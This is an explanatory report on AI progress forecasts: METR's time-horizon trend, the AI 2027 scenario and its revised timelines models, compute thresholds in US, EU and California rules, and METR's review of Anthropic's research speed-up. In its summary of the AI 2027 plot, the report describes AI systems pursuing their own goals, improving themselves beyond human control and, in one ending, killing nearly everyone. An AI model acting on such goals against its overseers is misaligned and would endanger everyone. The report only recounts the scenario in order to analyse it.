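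Human completion time could become a less reliable measure of difficulty as tasks get longer, because the relationship between the two may change beyond the 30 hours that the current tasks cover. Difficulty could again increase only slightly with human time, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, and horizons would then rise sharply with little improvement in ability. If difficulty instead increased faster, real improvement would hardly lengthen them.

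### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR's next update addressed the shortage of hard tasks by including much longer and more open-ended tasks than the original set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. AI systems did worse on work that required judgment.

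In one of the new tests, AI systems designed evaluations of other AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another test, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Developers' training methods are a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so they came from the part of software work where this training is most effective.

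METR's tasks were also unusually tidy. METR rated them on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues had found that AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on both messier and tidier ones. This is good evidence that moderate messiness lowers the horizon without changing the slope, but it is little evidence about tasks that would score 12 or 14, which METR's set did not include.

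METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains. Nathan Witkin, who critiqued the chart in Transformer, replied that these trends are not independent confirmation because many of them use guessed task lengths, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their systems heavily on all of those skills. Witkin is right that shared flaws make the agreement between the trends weaker evidence. But training can produce real progress in a skill, so his point about training mainly limits what the trends can show about skills that companies train less.

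### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared the trend with data on how AI performs in actual research work. OpenAI had published results from tasks inside the company, and Google had included similar data in the technical summary of its Gemini 4 Argon system. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80 percent success, benchmarks implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data did for the same systems, and 41 times as long as Google's did.

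METR had not measured those benchmark horizons. Naam used estimates inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the best system available on 1 September, the ECI method gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios are larger than the first pair because they compare each company's data with the strongest system from any company, rather than with its own. They imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

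One of three replies Naam lists to his argument is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This is a fair objection to the exact ratios, since converting an index into hours can introduce error, and METR has little reliable data above 16 hours to check the conversion against. But a 33-fold error would be about five doublings, which is a lot to attribute to the conversion alone.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A lead for Anthropic also would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's systems do so much worse on internal work than their benchmark scores suggest.

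The third reply is that some real requests are impossible, because they rest on a mistake or require access that the system doesn't have. If 10 percent of a company's tasks are impossible, a system has to succeed on 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. With a β of 0.6, this alone cuts its 80 percent horizon by more than half. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no system could reach 80 percent at any length. The size of the effect depends on how many such tasks the companies included.

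The 33-fold gap may also partly reflect whose working time was measured. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI systems on a small set of METR's internal programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own experienced researchers would need, adjusting for this difference could shrink the gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

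That would make the two sets of data easier to reconcile, but it would not support the popular reading of METR's chart. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer with little background knowledge. An employer who assumes it means two hours for an experienced employee will expect far too much of the AI.

The effect of Naam's comparison on forecasts depends on whether the gap is stable. If internal horizons remain 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they lag by about five doublings, almost exactly the number needed to go from 5 hours to a month. If horizons double every four months, a forecast of mid-2027 for month-long tasks would become early 2029 for real research work. The slope would still be useful despite this substantial delay.

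Naam argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to both the current level and the pace of change in real work. But four months is only about one doubling at the recent rate, and staff may give a system harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its measured horizon. A company could check this by giving each new system the same mix of internal tasks, including ones earlier systems failed.

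## The AI 2027 scenario and its timelines models

METR's trend predicts task lengths, but many readers want to know when AI systems will be able to do the work of AI researchers. In April 2025, a few weeks after METR published its chart, a small group called the AI Futures Project offered an answer in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the next few years with five research appendices and simulation code. In the story, superhuman AI arrives in 2027, though the group mostly expected it to take longer. The group then moved its dates even later, moved them earlier again, and returned to 2027 in November 2026.

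### The story and the forecast behind it

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Much of his reputation as a forecaster came from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post about the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "he got it all right," but then listed several misses, such as a predicted rise in AI propaganda that had not happened. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he had rewritten the new scenario to make it more engaging.

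Eli Lifland, another author, summarised the plot in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI systems get steadily better at programming through 2026 and speed up AI research. In early 2027, as they come close to automating all coding at the leading American company, China steals the company's system. The AI systems then improve themselves so quickly that they far surpass people at every cognitive task by the end of the year. After signs that the AI is pursuing its own goals, a committee of officials and executives has to vote on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down and, with some luck, keep control.

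The research published with AI 2027 had little effect on the year in its title, though readers will probably assume that it produced the date. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, and METR published its trend more than a year later. The group finished its forecasts of timelines and of the speed of later progress near the end of the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that these forecasts were mainly an explanation of the group's reasoning. The modelling did affect the group's beliefs, and Lifland's own dates became earlier because of it.

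### Extending the time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will be developed. A company could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition requires the system to carry out experiments, but not to choose them.

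Their first method extends METR's trend. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work. Lifland put it at 10 years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, and his 80 percent interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

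The shape of the curve was also a matter of judgment. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability, and Jurkovic 40 percent, to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Most of the remaining probability went to a constant doubling time. Ten working years is 20,000 hours, so Lifland's threshold is

log₂(20,000 / 0.25) ≈ 16.3 doublings

away from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, these take 73 months, until spring 2031. If each one is 10 percent shorter than the last, they take 37 months, until spring 2028. For Jurkovic's threshold, the figures are 45 and 29 months.

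The simulation then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough and subtracted about one because companies have better systems internally than they release. It also shortened the remaining time on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic each ran it many times with values drawn from their ranges, and each got a median of 2027.

### A curve that reaches infinity

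In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of these models. The best-known part concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90 percent as long, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. Suppose AI systems in 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds. They would be about 52 doublings from Lifland's threshold instead of 16. This would delay the superhuman coder by more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user who put 15 nanoseconds into the published code found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026,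 though the median moved to 2035.

In an appendix to the forecast, Lifland replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without changing anything else. The case for a superexponential curve is stronger at long horizons, so someone who starts from nanoseconds should also give that curve a lower probability. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it means that the forecaster has to keep the result sensible by judgment, because nothing in the equation does.

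His main argument for the curve is that AI systems will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length, which would make their horizon in some sense infinite. A trend that reaches infinity at a finite date has to bend upwards first. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because a system that can plan and correct its own mistakes over a century already has most of the skills it needs. Both arguments are plausible, but neither justifies 10 percent over 2 percent, or a bend that starts in 2025. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well, and by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to the critique, another reader recalled setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero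 when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when AI systems would score 1.5, roughly what the best human would get in eight hours. The top score at the time was about 0.6. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

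| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
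| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation shortened these times on the assumption that AI would speed up research, and gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then adjusted their forecasts for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, and arrived at 2030, 2028 and 2033.

Some of the gap estimates have very little evidence behind them. For work without automatic feedback, Lifland guessed three ranges, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them, and got a range of 0.8 to 45 months. He wrote that "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that." He deserves credit for publishing this, which lets readers judge how much to trust the six-month estimate in the table. That estimate looks much more solid when it appears as one of 20 inputs to a simulation.

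*Comments on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, objected that people are bad at listing what a task requires, so new gaps tend to appear once AI systems close the old ones. A reply pointed out that earlier benchmarks had been much further from real research work. Both may be right, because a list can start closer to the goal and still be incomplete. FutureSearch similarly noted in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. The row for "anything else" is supposed to cover whatever the forecasters missed, but their estimates for it differed by a factor of almost five.

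### Mistakes that critics found

titotal also showed that the RE-Bench curve in the appendix did not feed into the simulation. Fitting it had given a date in 2026, but the forecasters entered dates of their own, and Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment, and agreed that they should have made the adjustment clearer. They also rejected titotal's complaint that they had assumed a maximum score instead of estimating it from the data. They were right about this, since the unconstrained fit put the maximum near 0.5, although METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0.

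A more damaging mistake was that the group illustrated its forecast with a graph that its model had not produced. Alexander had called the graph "AI 2027's prediction", and people including Kokotajlo had compared new AI systems with it. The caption described each doubling as 15 percent easier than the last, while the code used 10 percent. The authors apologised and agreed that the graph did not represent a typical run.

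titotal's objection to the modelling of research speed turned out to be better than either side realised at first. The simulation assumed that AI's contribution to research would grow smoothly from a small speed-up in 2025 to a large one when the superhuman coder arrived. Running the formula backwards, titotal found that it made progress in 2025 about 66 percent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had added only 3 to 30 percent. The authors replied that they had not had time to look at this part closely.

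In December 2025 they disclosed a bug in the same formula. They had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. If research starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and ends at 8.5 times, the halfway point should have been

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.87

and the code gave 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) ≈ 3.06. The bug moved the median date of the superhuman coder by about nine months. The intended formula can't give a multiplier below 1 in any earlier year, so it would also have removed the problem that titotal found.

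The authors paid titotal $500 under a bounty programme for corrections. AI Futures Project's later, longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, disputes most of the criticisms and denies that the model was "bad". Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change accounted better for diminishing returns to research. The median for the first method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and for the second from December 2028 to March 2030.

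The remaining disagreement was about whether such a model is worth publishing. titotal objected to people making life decisions based on "shoddy toy models". The authors answered that people have to decide somehow, that this was the least bad model available, and that critics should offer a better one. But a critic can show that a model is unreliable without offering a replacement. In Parker's terms, the model was adequate for the modest purpose of showing that a superhuman coder by 2027 followed from assumptions that informed people held, but not for choosing between 2027 and 2032. By Lifland's account, the probability of a superhuman coder by 2027 stayed above 10 percent even without the superexponential curve.

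### A million visitors and one year

Within a few weeks, the group reported almost a million visitors to the scenario's website, 166,000 views of one podcast interview, and talks by its members at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. These figures show a large audience, but not reliance in the strict sense. The best evidence of reliance concerns individuals, since titotal had seen people base life decisions on the forecast and Lifland thought it had drawn people into working on AI safety.

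Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, argued in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that the emphasis on forecasting credentials made the scenario seem objective and nearly inevitable, and left readers with little sense of what they could change. Kokotajlo had told her that the group didn't expect to have enough influence to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that policy recommendations would follow. She thought he underrated his influence and should have published the recommendations with the scenario. Her interviewer, Jessica, added that the forecast would be hard to falsify, because the group could respond to any missed event by saying the general trend still held. The group later graded its specific predictions, which partly answers Jessica's objection.

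The title "AI 2027" made the misunderstanding worse. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, the group kept 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. The same post suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". A mode can come well before a median. If someone gives 10 percent to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, and spreads the other 70 percent thinly over the following decades, they consider 2027 the most likely year but still give AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving later.

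Newspapers then reported a retreat from a prediction that the group had not made. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with a newer median-based date, which exaggerated the change.
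- The same four outlets attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings.

Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group accepted some blame for the second error because it had not displayed its medians prominently. It could also have accepted some blame for the title, which gave readers a year before they saw any probability.

### The model of December 2025

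The press had been reacting to a new model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes in three stages. The first predicts when the "Automated Coder", a system that could replace a company's entire programming staff, will arrive. It still uses METR's time horizons, but relates them to effective compute instead of calendar time, so predicted progress slows if investment slows. The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and ends with a "superhuman AI researcher" that makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until gains run out.

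The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model with the superexponential curve had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller boost to research from early AI systems, which includes the effect of fixing the bug. The rest came in roughly equal parts from new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments. The group wrote that these modelling improvements had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had.

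Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and lengthened his timeline. However, Thomas Kwa pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that changing a single parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. This parameter sets how much less progress each doubling of the horizon requires than the one before. At 0.9, the 16.3 doublings to a 10-year horizon take as much progress as 8.2 doublings at the original difficulty. At 0.99, they take as much as 15.1. Kwa noted that there is little data on this parameter. Kokotajlo had found that a plain exponential would delay his own date by five years, to 2034.

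### Grading the scenario, and shorter timelines

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each measure, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65 and later raised it to about 0.75. In the original grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 0.75, and taking the median of the predictions would have given 0.84.

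The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Grading the time-horizon forecast properly required first deciding which curve was the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph. The graph is arguably the fairer test of what the public had been told, and the model run the fairer test of what the model implied.

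The authors chose the measures and graded their own predictions, but they published the full list, and a score of 0.65 isn't flattering. It is still a decent result for a scenario they had presented as faster than they expected.

The forecast dates then started to move earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's newer measurements. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter horizon alone removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

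By August the group had lost some of its faith in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways of setting the date. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the extra speed at five months:

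log₂(19 / 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. But estimates of current uplift ranged from 1.04 to 1.2 in a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards, and the estimate was 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The same calculation gives about May 2029 starting from 1.2 and September 2027 starting from 4. This range is much narrower than 2028 to 2050, so the new method was an improvement.

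All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people set the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams. The table shows how the medians moved.

| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
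| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### Back to 2027

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

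Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It also estimated that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

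Such a surprise can mean that the model is wrong, that the new estimate is wrong, or that something unlikely has happened. To raise a 4 percent probability above 50 percent, the evidence has to be more than 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.96 / 0.04). Outsiders can't judge whether METR's assessment was that strong, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The authors concluded that the model was wrong. That is reasonable for a model with so many guessed parameters, but their new date then depended heavily on evidence that their readers could not see.

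They then used the same model to forecast, keeping only the simulated runs in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months later. This date deserves little weight because the matching runs were rare and came from a model that the forecasters had just found to be mistaken, for reasons they had not worked out. Their simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, depend less on that model. One extended the recent rate of progress in research taste, and another extended Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI had automated.

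### Revision as a virtue and as a warning

The AI Futures Project makes its work easier to criticise than most forecasters do. It published its code, paid people who found mistakes, graded its own predictions and gave reasons for each change of date. Its revisions also went in both directions, which is a good sign because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. The August model also gave fast acceleration a low enough probability that three months of evidence could count against the model.

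The size of the revisions is harder to defend. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by that November. Some of this change reflects real surprises about AI, but by the group's account, the move to later dates in 2025 came mostly from changes to the model. A well-constrained model's forecast wouldn't shift by five years when its builders improve how they represent one process, or by 22 years when someone changes one parameter. The group's stated ranges were usually wide enough to contain its later medians, so it did not hide the uncertainty. But anyone who planned around a single median was relying on a figure much less stable than its decimal places suggested.

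The title of the November update said that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "After All". An intelligence explosion that year would not validate the April 2025 model, which gave early dates partly because of a bug and a neglect of diminishing returns, both since corrected. Oreskes and colleagues had warned that two errors can cancel out and make a faulty model look right.

The new forecast should be easier to test, since its deadline is the end of 2027. But it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and its authors call for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If companies take that advice, the forecast will have had a large influence on AI development, but nobody will be able to check whether it was right.

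## Forecasts built into laws and company safety policies

Legislators who put a forecast into a statute can't revise it as easily as the AI Futures Project could revise its dates. Between 2023 and 2025, the US federal government, the European Union and California wrote rules for AI systems trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. These rules are based on the assumption that the systems above that threshold will be the dangerous ones, though they don't include a predicted date.

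### Three compute thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (in force August 2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the system, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
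| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new system and report critical incidents; firms with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, but its figure of 10²⁶ is now in California law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also used the figure, partly because smaller, specialised systems might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure. According to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law by then. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those that New York and Illinois have enacted on the most advanced AI systems.

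The prediction is most explicit in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a system trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced systems. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The European Commission can also include systems below the threshold, or change the threshold.

### A training run that reaches 10²⁵

Suppose a developer follows the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Compute is about 6*ND*, so with *D* = 20*N* the run reaches the EU threshold when

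120*N*² = 10²⁵, or *N* ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹

This is a system with about 290 billion parameters, trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a large training run, so 10,000 of them would need about 29 days to train it. Reaching California's threshold would take the same chips 290 days.

A developer can train a small model for a very long time without approaching either compute threshold. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in training and would have needed over 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

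A compute threshold can identify dangerous systems only if more compute lowers loss, lower loss increases ability, and greater ability increases danger. Scaling laws strongly support only the first of these links. The compute needed for a given ability also has to stay fairly constant, because the legal threshold does.

### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the thresholds as a first filter. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts, when there is no system to test yet. The calculation takes little effort, and outsiders can verify it. The thresholds also spare small firms and university groups, which can't afford such large runs. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect guide to risk. They would use it only to identify systems that need a closer look, and would choose safeguards based on tests of the system itself.

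In Parker's terms, they claim that compute is adequate for a narrow purpose. A filter like this is still useful if it flags many harmless systems, since testing them costs little compared with training them, but not if it misses many dangerous ones.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to identify risky systems reliably. For example, a small version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, a large system released a year earlier, in 2023, with about a fifth of the compute. Developers can also improve a system after pretraining with little extra compute, or let it work longer on each answer, which doesn't count as training. Hooker prefers a threshold that is adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

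The estimates of algorithmic progress quoted earlier, with halving times of six to eight months, support her argument. They imply that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of between 2^(36/8) ≈ 23 and 2^(36/6) = 64 in the three years after the executive order. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would have taken 1.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Heim and Koessler had also said that regulators should update the thresholds, so the two sides disagreed less about whether thresholds should stay fixed than about whether compute was worth using at all.

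### Most Claude models fell below the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan published a figure that tests the thresholds directly. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. He added that many had used "considerably less" and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

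The 10²⁶ threshold did badly at identifying frontier systems, missing most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in a year. SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company, because Kaplan's "most" suggests that some of its models exceeded the threshold. But the duty to publish a report applies to each new model above 10²⁶, so it did not cover most of that year's Claude models.

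The European threshold may have done better. A system that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below the 10²⁶ threshold but well above the European one of 10²⁵, and Kaplan's statement doesn't establish how many Claude models used less than 10²⁵. It also doesn't show that compute no longer predicts ability. Vladimir_Nesov, who estimates AI companies' compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the strongest Claude systems having used more than 10²⁶. So the systems that used the most compute within one company may still be the most capable, even if the legal threshold is in the wrong place.

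backslashN was more worried about international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier systems need less compute than the proposal assumes, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Suppose Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest systems, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods need only a third as much. Reproducing it would then still take 10²⁶. That is a fair answer for now, but the next improvement in methods would put such a system below the line.

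Nesov, an informed outsider, had earlier guessed that a series of Claude Opus models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations of compute. He now thinks that some of them used less than 10²⁶. If so, his earlier guess was more than three times too high for those models. Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders can verify compute, but this is true only if the outsiders can see the records of the developer or its cloud provider.

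### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, includes a threshold for how fast AI is improving. METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the closest any outsider has come to checking whether Anthropic had reached that threshold.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the team free use of its AI systems.

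The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' systems, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' systems.

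The result also depends on systems the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic document put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal systems raised it to 1.9. Someone looking only at released systems could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend.

METR combined this with other evidence to estimate a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Non-AI factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is another reason to doubt that a compute threshold would have detected the change.

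METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers, which is plausible, and publishing it might have made the problem worse. But even the people who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

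METR disclosed facts that bear on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The news agency AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This summary omits that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. METR's trend, also based on such tasks, had already proved a doubtful guide to ordinary work.

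### A threshold met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy defines the acceleration threshold as two years' worth of progress in one year. The company compares its pace with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed much to research, and with the pace it would expect without AI's help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic can "observe or expect" such a doubling to meet the threshold. A separate route applies if a single system could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost.

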